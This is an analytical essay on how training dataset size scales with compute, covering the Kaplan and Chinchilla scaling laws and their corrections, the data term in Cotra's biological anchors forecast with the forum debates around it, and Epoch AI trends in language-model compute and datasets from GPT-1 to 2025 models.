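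The exponent in the top row is higher than the 0.73 that Kaplan's team published because they had adjusted their figure for batch size. Before the adjustment, the figure was 0.88.

The last layer of a language model converts its internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this layer out of both the parameter count and the compute. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but it understated the total by about 90% in the smallest ones. Because the uncounted share shrinks as models grow, the counted part grows faster than the whole model, and the exponent comes out too high.

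Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's team warmed up every model for 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. Many small models should ideally have finished training around then or earlier, but they needed extra tokens to get past the warm-up. This inflated the apparent optimal number of tokens at small budgets, so the optimum seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased. The fixed batch size also held back small models, because it left them only a few hundred training steps.

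All these problems were worst at small scale, and the 2020 study relied mostly on small models. Their distorted results gave the fitted straight line the wrong slope, and the error grew when readers extended that line to models a hundred times larger.

Pearce and Song attribute much more of the gap to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team also left out the embedding, the table that converts each token into numbers at the start of the network. According to Pearce and Song's formula, vocabulary parameters make up half of a model with about 20 million parameters. They assumed the Chinchilla loss law was true, simulated Kaplan's range of model sizes, and counted parameters as Kaplan did. This gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the published 0.73. They also trained five very small models and got an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embedding.

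The two explanations differ in how much they attribute to parameter counting, warm-up and tuning. However, both teams got exponents near one half after correcting the method, and both found that the learning-rate schedule mattered little.

### What the exponents imply about data growth

The two results give very different estimates of data growth when compute is used as a stand-in for data. If the compute for the largest training run rises 10,000-fold, the 2020 exponents imply that the best model size grows about 830-fold and the number of tokens only about 12-fold. The 2022 exponents imply that each grows 100-fold.

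Data therefore grows with compute under either result, but so slowly under the 2020 one that a forecaster could reasonably have treated it as minor. For the 300,000-fold rise in compute in OpenAI's 2018 trend, the 2020 exponents would imply 30 times the data, compared with about 550 times under the square-root rule.

The gap is even wider in absolute terms because the 2022 result also changed the starting point. Extending GPT-3's 300 billion tokens with the 2020 exponents gives 3.6 trillion tokens for a run with 10,000 times GPT-3's compute. The rule of 20 gives about 100 trillion, partly because tokens grow faster with compute and partly because GPT-3 should have been trained on about one trillion tokens with its compute budget.

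These are numbers of tokens processed. In DeepMind's experiments they were also numbers of distinct tokens, because no run completed a full pass through its dataset. The loss law doesn't cover training runs where the developer runs out of new text and has to repeat text already used.

### Checks on the 2022 result

Besiroglu and colleagues found an error in the 2022 paper, though correcting it strengthened the main conclusion. DeepMind had not released its data, so Besiroglu's team recovered 240 training runs from a graph in the paper, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. The published constants for the loss law fitted the recovered data badly, and refitting the law gave different ones.

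The published constants also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the rest of the paper. The training-curve and fixed-budget methods gave about 20, and DeepMind had trained Chinchilla at 20. The constants were off partly because of rounding and partly because DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. The early stop also produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. The refitted constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

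For budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the refit is still consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 10²⁶ FLOP, that means about 8 trillion to 26 trillion tokens. The token range is proportionally narrower because, at a fixed budget, a higher ratio also means a smaller model, so the number of tokens grows only with the square root of the ratio.

Another possible weakness is that the model sizes listed in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from the sizes calculated from the models' dimensions. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed this mismatch and, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, repeated the analysis with three versions of the parameter counts. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time.

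They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts to see which errors would undermine the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio but left it constant across budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters was more damaging, because it changes small models by a large percentage and large models hardly at all. Adjustments of up to about 40 million parameters, nearly the size of the smallest model, moved α anywhere from 0.199 to 0.481. If β stays at 0.37, tokens would then grow anywhere from 26-fold to 187-fold over a 10,000-fold rise in compute. Leaving out the embedding is roughly this kind of error, which helps explain how a detail of parameter counting could make the 2020 study's result so inaccurate.

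Recent experiments support a constant ratio of tokens to parameters more clearly than they support a ratio of 20. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, trained over 500 models on 11 datasets, at budgets up to about 10²² FLOP. The best ratio was typically 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, with no clear trend as compute increased. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a ratio of 11 would mean training on about 13.5 trillion tokens, compared with 18 trillion at a ratio of 20.

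Better data might explain a lower ratio of tokens to parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found that the best ratio is lower when the text is of higher quality. But filtered and unfiltered text gave similar ratios in the Apple study, so quality can't be the whole explanation.

Two 2026 papers warn about extrapolating the loss law from too narrow a set of runs. If every run has the same number of tokens per parameter, N and D always rise together and the fit can't easily separate their effects. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, the Chinchilla formula fitted to such runs explained on average 78% of the variation in loss at other ratios, and Kaplan's formula 50%. *Skaling* compared the Chinchilla formula with an alternative on the Farseer runs. Their errors on the most distant predictions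 were similar when both were fitted to the full set of training runs, but the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large when both were fitted to a smaller, L-shaped selection.

### How much a poor split costs

Even a developer who knew the best split exactly wouldn't have to use it. The loss changes slowly near its minimum, because the extra parameters in a somewhat oversized model make up for most of the effect of training on less text. The table shows this for a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, using the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues. The last column gives the share of the budget that would reach the same loss with the best split.

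| Model size | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss | Rise in loss | Compute needed with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too large | 959 billion | 0.17 trillion | 0.2 | 2.011 | 2.6% | 18% |
| 3 times too large | 288 billion | 0.58 trillion | 2 | 1.971 | 0.6% | 66% |
| 2 times too large | 192 billion | 0.87 trillion | 4.5 | 1.964 | 0.2% | 84% |
| Best | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 18 | 1.960 | none | 100% |
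| 2 times too small | 48 billion | 3.5 trillion | 73 | 1.964 | 0.2% | 84% |
| 3 times too small | 32 billion | 5.2 trillion | 163 | 1.971 | 0.6% | 66% |
| 10 times too small | 9.6 billion | 17 trillion | 1,800 | 2.010 | 2.6% | 18% |

The top row is probably too optimistic. The formula fits badly when a model is trained on very little text for its size, and Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were so high.

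Small differences in loss, such as this 0.6% rise, can matter. By the same constants, the loss for Gopher's parameters and tokens is only 1.3% higher than for Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU (though other changes may have contributed). The best split could also have matched Gopher's predicted loss with half the compute. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid large errors, but a model that is two times too large or too small wastes about 16% of the budget, and other considerations can easily outweigh that.

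Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that models somewhat larger or smaller than the best size need only a little extra compute, and that researchers usually trained smaller models for longer because of hardware limits. A smaller model is also cheaper to run. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues add in *Power Lines* (2025) that it can be faster to train. They found that longer training runs can use larger batches efficiently, which lets a developer spread the work over more chips.

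This makes it harder to infer dataset size from compute. Suppose a forecaster knows that a developer used 10²⁴ FLOP and came within 0.6% of the lowest possible loss. According to the table, the number of tokens could be anywhere from about 0.6 trillion to 5 trillion, a ninefold range.

Estimates of growth are even less certain, because the split between parameters and tokens can be off at both ends. If compute rises 10,000-fold and the number of tokens is within a factor of three of the best value at both the start and the end, data may have grown anywhere from 11-fold to 900-fold. The 12-fold growth implied by the 2020 exponents is just inside that range. A developer could have followed those exponents over the whole rise without ever wasting much more than a third of the compute, as long as the split was optimal midway through.

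## How the biological anchors report handled training data

A scaling law starts from a compute budget and gives a model size and a number of tokens. Cotra (2020) worked in the other direction in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She took a model size from estimates of the human brain, inferred how much data a model of that size would need, and calculated the training compute from there.

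Ajeya Cotra wrote the biological anchors report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It estimates when developers could afford the compute to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Unlike the 2018 trend, Cotra's calculation has an explicit term for training data. That term covers how much data a model would need, but the calculation doesn't account for whether anyone could supply it.

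### The formula

Cotra's main estimates use this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

**F** is the compute the model uses per subjective second, the time the model needs to process as much information as a person takes in during one second. For text, Epoch AI puts that amount at about three or four words. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She assumed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need about ten times as much, so F is 10¹⁶.

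**P** is the number of parameters. Typical networks use between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, and Cotra expected a model working at human speed to make between 0.1 and 10 passes a second. From the resulting range, she chose about 30 FLOP per parameter per second. That gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

In the biological anchors report, a model with P parameters needs K × P^α data points. Cotra's central value for α is about 0.8, and a worked example uses K = 1,700. With that exponent, a model ten times as large needs about 6.3 times as many data points.

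H, the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. Each data point is a stretch of experience of length H. The horizon is short for next-token prediction, where feedback is almost immediate, and years long for a model that spends years writing a novel and is graded only at the end.

In this formula, the estimate for the brain largely determines the amount of data. If F rises tenfold, P rises tenfold with it, the number of data points rises 6.3-fold, and training compute rises 63-fold. (The formula has no separate factor for the backward pass, but a factor of three hardly matters given how uncertain the other terms are.)

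### A worked case, and why it misses the report's median

With 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, P^0.8 is about 3.8 × 10¹¹. Multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or about two per parameter. If each data point lasts 32 subjective seconds, the model needs 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds of experience, which is about 660 million years. By Cotra's estimate, a person would take about 3,000 years to read the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used for GPT-3.

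At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, the training run takes 2 × 10³² FLOP. Cotra's median for short horizons, which span 1 to 1,000 seconds with a midpoint of 32, is only about 10³¹ FLOP. The table repeats the calculation for her other two ranges, and its last column shows how many data points each median would imply if F and H took their central values.

| Horizon | Midpoint | FLOP from central values | Cotra's median | Data points implied by her median |
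|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ | 31 trillion |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ | 95 trillion |
| Long | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸ | 320 trillion |

The central values give 650 trillion data points, more than any of the medians imply. Cotra got her medians by giving each quantity a probability distribution, combining the distributions and taking the middle of the result. That can be far from the product of the central values if some distributions are lopsided.

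The number of data points is the most likely source of the gap, because α is an exponent on a very large number. Lowering α from 0.8 to 0.7 cuts the number of data points from 650 trillion to 23 trillion. A commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the report's median as 22 trillion data points. Training on that many at 32 seconds each would take 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, close to the short-horizon median.

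This explanation doesn't work for every row. With 22 trillion data points, a one-year horizon would need 7 × 10³⁶ FLOP, well below the 10³⁸ in the report. The published figures also vary. Epoch AI's guide lists about 10³² FLOP for short horizons and 10³⁷ for long ones. Tenfold differences in these medians are too small to support an argument about data.

Another of Cotra's calculations contains what looks like a misprint. She estimates the compute needed to train a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. The horizon is one hour, and the model uses 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and has at least 3 billion parameters, which puts it between a bee and a mouse. The report prints the calculation as 3,600 × 10¹¹ × (1,700 × (10¹¹)^0.8) and gives the answer as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

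Those factors multiply to about 4 × 10²⁶. The expression uses 10¹¹, the compute per second, where the parameter count should be. With 3 billion parameters, the product is 2.3 × 10²⁵, which matches both Cotra's total and her cost estimate of $200 million.

The corrected calculation requires 65 billion data points, each an hour spent learning a game, or about 7.4 million years of play. Cotra suggested that attempts at this kind of learning had achieved little because models were too small and horizons too short, "assuming that training data is not a bottleneck". The $200 million covers only compute, not the cost of making enough different games.

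### Anchors that count experience as time

Cotra considered six hypotheses about how much compute a transformative model would need. Three use the formula with short, medium and long horizons. A fourth, the genome anchor, uses the same formula but sets the number of parameters at 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, such a model needs only about 21 billion data points, although each lasts between one and 32 years. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a compact model. If they could, she argued, a model that learns video games quickly would cost only about $2 million to train, and someone would probably have built one.

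The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to get 10²⁴ FLOP. Experience enters the calculation as the time a person takes to grow up and reach peak productivity, not as a number of data points.

Cotra then raised this figure about a thousandfold, partly because existing systems needed far more experience than people do. She estimated that GPT-3 trained on about 100 human lifetimes of experience, OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, on about 200, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, on 10,000. The increase also allowed for less efficient designs and for what babies know at birth. Cotra didn't say how much of the increase was due to each factor, so the lifetime anchor doesn't imply any particular dataset size.

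Cotra's adjusted figure of 10²⁷ FLOP would give a model with F = 10¹⁶ about 10¹¹ subjective seconds of experience, roughly what GPT-3 had. By the formula, a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need thousands of times as many data points, even if each lasted only a second. This gap was one of her reasons for doubting the lifetime anchor. Her median rose to about 10²⁸ after she ruled out or gave less weight to amounts of compute that developers could already afford, since nobody had produced transformative AI with them.

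The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra estimated that evolution had taken about 10¹⁶ seconds, with 10²¹ animals alive at a time, each performing about 10⁴ FLOP/s, as a nematode worm might. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP, which corresponds to 10³⁷ seconds of individual experience. Nobody had to collect that experience, because the natural world provided it.

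A developer repeating evolution would have to simulate a world for the animals to live in. Cotra counted only the compute for the animals' brains, since she thought running the model would probably take more compute than running its environment. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra* questions this assumption and objects to using the anchor as an upper bound. If simulating the world takes more compute than simulating the brains, the estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP is too low because it leaves out the compute needed to produce the data.

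Cotra gave the short, medium and long horizons weights of 20%, 30% and 15%, the genome anchor 10%, the lifetime anchor 5% and the evolution anchor 10%. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training would take more compute than any of these hypotheses. The data requirement depends on the number of parameters under the three horizon hypotheses and the genome anchor, which together carry 75% of the weight.

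### How long a data point lasts

Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Moving from the middle of the short range to the middle of the long range multiplies compute by a million, while the number of data points stays the same.

Cotra's case for long horizons starts with the fact that people learn new skills from far fewer examples than neural networks do. She expected a transformative model to need this ability and doubted that researchers could program it directly. They might instead have to train the model on learning itself (meta-learning). Evolution presumably selected animals for the same ability, and the benefit of a change took about a generation, or months to years, to show.

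Developers can also shorten the horizon by training a model to imitate experts, rewarding intermediate steps that they expect to pay off later, or breaking a long task into short ones. OpenAI Five played Dota 2 well with a horizon of about two minutes, although by Cotra's figures a game lasts around twenty minutes. It was so good at fast combat that mediocre long-term strategy was enough to win.

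Most training would mix short and long lessons, and the average length, or effective horizon, depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's models, some fraction of the data goes to one-second lessons, the same fraction of the remainder goes to ten-second lessons, and so on up to a billion seconds. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested the effect of horizon length in a deliberately simple setting. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Their program looked at one handwritten digit per step, guessed what it was, and immediately got a reward if the guess was right. The digits came in random order, so a guess had no effect on later rewards.

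Hilton's team then made the algorithm also credit each guess with later rewards, over horizons of 1 to 256 steps. Those rewards carried no information about the guess, so a longer horizon added noise to the feedback without changing the task. They trained networks of several sizes at each horizon and found that a longer horizon mostly changed the coefficient in the relationship between compute and the best model size, and left the exponent about the same. This supports the form of Cotra's formula, in which H multiplies the data requirement and α stays fixed.

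The paper discussed in the forum post *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* doesn't support the assumption that the number of samples required is simply proportional to the horizon length, H. According to a comment on the post, that number is the sum of a fixed part that depends on the task and a part that grows with the horizon. If the fixed part were 99 million samples and each step of horizon added another million, going from 1 step to 100 would roughly double the requirement, from 100 million to 199 million, instead of multiplying it by 100.

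Cotra's formula may therefore overstate how much training long horizons require. But the program in the experiment got a reward at every step, and a real long task may offer very few rewards, which could raise the amount of training again. The experiment also covered a 256-fold range of horizons, compared with a billionfold range in the report.

Hilton and colleagues also ran experiments on more realistic tasks. On three simple video games, the best model size grew as compute to a power between 0.40 and 0.65. In Cotra's terms, α was between about 0.5 and 1.5, a range that includes her 0.8. On a one-on-one version of Dota 2, the exponent was 0.76, which gives an α of only about 0.3. Hilton and colleagues treat these exponents as uncertain, partly because they measured different compute budgets at different points in the same run instead of tuning a separate run for each.

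For a given amount of compute, the best models for these games were smaller than the best models for generating text or images, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, so they learned from more examples per parameter. Hilton's team suspected that longer horizons were the reason, but differences in network design may also have contributed.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that horizon length can't predict training compute in practice. The theory has some support, because feedback over longer periods is noisier and more samples are needed to average out the noise. However, measuring the horizon of a real task takes careful experiments, and even leading labs have made mistakes with similar measurements. A developer can also train a model mostly on short tasks and add a little training on long ones. Chatbots are trained this way,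 first to predict the next token and then with human feedback on whole answers. Applying the horizon of the final task to all the training data would greatly overstate the compute needed.

### What the 2022 scaling result changed

In her 2022 update, Cotra said she based her data exponent of 0.8 largely on the 2020 results of Kaplan and colleagues. It is close to the exponent in their rule for avoiding overfitting, which requires much faster data growth than their rule for using compute efficiently.

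The Chinchilla paper then found that data should grow in proportion to parameters, which corresponds to an α of 1. In the comments on nostalgebraist's post *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), people soon asked what this meant for Cotra's forecast. Jacob Hilton, the horizon experiments' lead author, gave the example of a transformative model 100,000 times the size of existing ones. With an exponent of 0.8, it would need 10,000 times as much data as they did. With an exponent of 1, it would need 100,000 times as much, so training would take ten times as much compute as the report had estimated. Hilton thought this would delay the forecast by a few years for those who relied on the neural network anchors.

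The correction would have been much larger if Cotra had used Kaplan's compute-efficient rule. Data for the larger model would then have grown only about 70-fold, and switching to an exponent of 1 would have raised the estimate about 1,400-fold.

The Chinchilla paper showed developers how to reach any given level of performance with less compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thought this should shorten timelines overall. In his view, forecasters should respond by lowering their estimate of how many parameters a transformative model needs.

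nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, agreed that real progress should speed up, unless finding the data became a practical problem. The report's forecast would nevertheless move later, because Cotra had fixed the parameter count by comparing the model with the brain. The forecast waits for a model that costs as much to run as a brain, however capable smaller models become in the meantime.

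Cotra and Kokotajlo disagree about what to hold constant. A developer can reach a given level of performance, such as Gopher's, with less compute by training a smaller model on more text. Cotra's calculation fixes the model size, so the developer needs more tokens and therefore more compute. Kokotajlo's reasoning seems the better guide to when a capability will arrive, because a developer who wants the capability can choose a smaller model.

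A commenter on Cotra's update gave a biological reason why a model much smaller than a brain could perform as well by training on more data than any person could take in. An animal can double its training data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, so brains may be larger than a compute-optimal learner would be, to compensate for limited experience.

The size of the correction is also uncertain. nostalgebraist pointed out that Cotra's probability distribution for the exponent was broad and already gave substantial weight to values of 1 and above. Hilton's factor of ten applies to someone who had been sure the exponent was 0.8, so the report's combined estimate changes by less.

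Cotra accepted that a model of a given size needed more data than she had thought, but her median timeline still moved from about 2050 to about 2040. She had decided that automating AI research might be enough to transform the world, and that models might manage it without compute-intensive meta-learning. That made short horizons more plausible, and moving from medium to short horizons cuts the compute required by a factor of about 1,000, far more than the new exponent could add. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the report's original dates now look late mainly because algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had assumed.

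### Whether the data would exist

Cotra acknowledged that compute might become affordable before the necessary data existed. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, a defence of the report against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes her warning that the model probably overestimates the chance of transformative AI in the near term, around 2025. Datasets, robustness testing or regulation could hold developers back even if they could afford the compute. But her calculation has no term for any of these delays, so its dates only estimate when enough compute will be affordable.

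The defence is that the forecast is a soft upper bound, because by the time developers can afford this brute-force method, they will have built transformative AI either this way or in some cheaper way. But that bound also depends on data, since developers can't use the brute-force method if the training examples don't exist, however much money they have.

During the debate over the defence, a reader using the name greghb, who had worked on tests for language models, objected that the field had been lucky with GPT-3, because people had already written an enormous amount of training data for predicting the next word. Once text stopped producing gains, developers would have no equally obvious use for their compute. He argued that nobody knew which datasets or environments would produce general intelligence in a machine, so a forecast that left them out could be seriously wrong.

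He was concerned about what models could learn from the data as well as how much of it there was. He gave the example of a physics textbook with the answers at the back. A model that understood physics would predict those answers better, so in principle a model could learn physics by predicting text. But no one had shown that existing text contained enough information to teach a model physics, and researchers had no good way to test whether a model was learning it.

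Kokotajlo replied that developers can usually buy more data. A company that spends $10 billion on compute for one training run could spend a tenth as much to have 2,000 professionals build environments and collect examples for five years, at $100,000 a year each. They would need to succeed on only one transformative task. He also pointed out that people become generally intelligent with little data. greghb answered that evolution had prepared the human brain to learn quickly, whereas Cotra's forecast assumed networks that start without that advantage.

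Kokotajlo's budget buys 10,000 person-years of professional work. The worked case with a 32-second horizon requires 660 million years of experience, so the professionals could not produce it by hand, and he didn't suggest that they would. They would have to build simulators that generate experience automatically, or find and sort existing records. Money can clearly speed up that work, but the budget doesn't show that simulators or records good enough for a transformative task can be obtained.

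He also argued that Cotra's framework already allowed for a severe data shortage. He interpreted her 10% probability that no amount of compute in the report would be enough as including roughly a 5% chance of such a shortage. In the report, however, Cotra assumed that developers had the data and environments they needed when she estimated that 10%, so any risk of a shortage comes on top of it.

A later reply, apparently by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, agreed with greghb on most of these points. It called the lack of data and environments one of the most compelling objections to the report, stronger than the points Yudkowsky had focused on, and agreed that the report should have discussed it more. Kokotajlo, too, wanted a version that modelled data requirements explicitly.

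The reply still defended the report's approximate dates. It argued that compute was an important limit at the time, and that developers would turn their money and effort to data if data became the main limit. The internet already held a vast amount of information and was still growing. Companies could also record their researchers at work or design products that collected data. These are reasons to expect more data, but they don't give a rate of growth to compare with the requirement in Cotra's formula.

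The data requirement also depends on the horizon. The commenter who gave the report's median as 22 trillion data points compared it with an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of public text, a sevenfold gap. This comparison treats each data point as one token. At a horizon of 32 seconds, a data point is about 100 tokens of reading, which widens the gap to more than 600-fold.

No collection of human writing would be nearly large enough for long horizons. Cotra imagined many copies of a model competing and cooperating in simulated worlds for years of subjective time, running much faster than real time, with only a tiny share of their experience coming from human interaction. The reply attributed to Karnofsky contains a similar suggestion, based on the view that most of what makes the human environment challenging is competition with other people, and a prediction that such training would need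 a lot of compute. The supply of data would then grow with compute, as it did for AlphaGo Zero, provided that the skills learned in the simulation carried over to the real world.

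## Whether datasets grew with compute after 2018

Cotra's formula estimates how much data a future model would need, but it doesn't show whether real datasets grew with compute. Language models since 2018 offer the best test of that, because developers have published both dataset size and training compute for many of them. Nearly all of them also learn from text, so their datasets are easier to compare than those behind OpenAI's 2018 graph.

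### How fast training compute grew

Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute for most of the systems they studied doubled every 5.7 months between 2010 and 2022, or about 4.3-fold growth a year. They treated 16 very large models from late 2015 onwards as a separate group, in which compute doubled every 9.9 months (range 7.7 to 17.1), or 2.3-fold growth a year. This slower rate is tentative because they chose these models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold.

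Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many estimates. Training compute grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018 among models in the top ten for compute at release, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9. That figure excludes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which used most of their compute to generate games to learn from. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3-fold because they raise the starting point. Compute for the ten largest language models grew faster, at 5.0-fold a year from mid-2020 to May 2024, though the interval is 3.1 to 7.3.

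The latest figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, is also fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. It covers the five largest language models at any given time since 2020. At that rate, the quantity doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

### How fast datasets grew

Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, but gives no margin of error. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) had earlier fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found growth of 2.4-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 3.0. Over five years, datasets would grow roughly 690-fold at the higher rate and 80-fold at the lower one.

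Any such trend reflects both the growth of the largest datasets and the disappearance of small academic ones from Epoch AI's table. Of the table's 16 language models from 2017, ten trained on two million words or fewer, mostly because researchers were competing on small standard benchmarks. The smallest dataset in the table for 2025 has three trillion words.

In these figures, Epoch AI counts each example once, however many times the model trains on it (Our World in Data, 2026). For older models, this count can be very different from the number of tokens processed. RoBERTa, Facebook's 2019 language model, processed about 2 trillion tokens but had a dataset of only 32 billion. GPT-3's dataset was about 12 times as large, yet GPT-3 processed only 300 billion tokens. From RoBERTa to GPT-3, compute and distinct data rose while the number of tokens processed fell.

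Individual entries can also be quite inaccurate. Epoch AI lists 1.6 trillion for LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, almost ten times the 168 billion training tokens that *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gives. A dataset can be larger than the amount a developer trains on. The entries also mix words and tokens. GPT-3's 370 billion is apparently a word count, since it matches three quarters of the 499 billion tokens OpenAI assembled, while Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion is a token count. Counting tokens instead of words raises a figure by about a third, which matters little over several years of growth.

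### Comparing the two rates

Suppose compute multiplies by g each year and data multiplies by h. Data then grows as compute to the power k, where g^k = h, so

k = ln(h) / ln(g)

With fivefold growth in compute and 3.7-fold growth in data, k is ln 3.7/ln 5, or about 0.81. Ten times as much compute would then go with about 6.5 times as much data, compared with 3.2 times as much under the square-root rule, where k is 0.5.

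The result depends heavily on which two series a forecaster compares.

| Compute series | Growth in compute per year | k if data grew 3.7-fold a year | k if data grew 2.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| AI models in all fields, since 2010 | 4.4-fold | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Notable models in all fields, 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 0.93 | 0.62 |
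| Notable language models, June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5-fold | 0.58 | 0.39 |

None of the pairs of data and compute series is a perfect match. The two data series cover language models of all sizes, while the fivefold compute series covers only the largest. Epoch AI's 9.5-fold compute series also covers all sizes, but over a shorter period, when language models were catching up with the compute already used elsewhere in AI.

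Every value of k is positive, so datasets grew with compute. But the range from 0.39 to 0.93 is too wide to confirm or rule out the square-root rule. If compute grows fivefold a year, data should grow 2.2-fold a year under the rule. That rate is within the interval from Villalobos and colleagues but far below the 3.7-fold figure.

### From GPT-1 to Megatron-Turing NLG

Comparing individual models avoids the problem of mismatched samples. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's training compute rose about 17,000-fold from GPT-1 in June 2018 to GPT-3 in May 2020, while its dataset grew about 370-fold. Dataset size therefore grew as compute to the power k, with k at 0.61. A forecaster who tracked only OpenAI's compute over these two years would have been right to assume that its datasets were growing fast.

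The relationship between compute and dataset size then broke down. The table below gives parameters, training tokens and compute for GPT-3 and some of its successors. Token counts for the first five models come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and the rest from Epoch AI, with PaLM's 580 billion words converted to tokens. Compute is six times parameters times tokens, which is within about 25% of Epoch AI's estimates.

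| Model | Date | Parameters used per token (N) | Tokens (D) | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 0.30 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | August 2021 | 178 billion | 0.30 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 530 billion | 0.27 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 280 billion | 0.30 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.1 |
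| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 20 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | 0.77 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 29 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 210 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 16 trillion | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 250 |
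| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,600 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 32 billion | 14 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 440 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B | July 2025 | 35 billion | 7.5 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 210 |

AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 was close to GPT-3 in model size and amount of training data. Microsoft and NVIDIA then built Megatron-Turing NLG, which had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on slightly fewer tokens. It used 2.7 times as much training compute as GPT-3, and all of the increase came from the larger model. Much of *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) describes the infrastructure for spreading such a large model over many chips.

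Developers of the largest models could have collected more text, but under the 2020 scaling law they had little reason to, so the token count stayed constant. By Epoch AI's figures, Google had trained mT5-XXL, a multilingual model, on a dataset of about a trillion tokens by October 2020. Naver's HyperCLOVA, a South Korean model similar in size to GPT-3, used 560 billion in September 2021.

### Catching up after 2022

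After the Chinchilla result, developers began training large models on more data relative to their size, though not immediately. Google released PaLM less than a week later with 1.4 tokens per parameter. Meta's OPT-175B followed in May 2022 with a dataset of 180 billion tokens, smaller than GPT-3's. Meta's LLaMA-65B, released in February 2023, was among the first large models after Chinchilla with about 20 tokens per parameter.

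Token counts then rose steeply. Meta trained Llama 2-70B on 2 trillion tokens and, nine months later, Llama 3-70B on 15 trillion. The two models have the same number of parameters, so by the formula compute and data both rose 7.5-fold, which makes k about 1. Three months after that, Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, which took about six times the compute of Llama 3-70B but used nearly the same amount of text. Almost all of the extra compute went to parameters, so k was almost 0.

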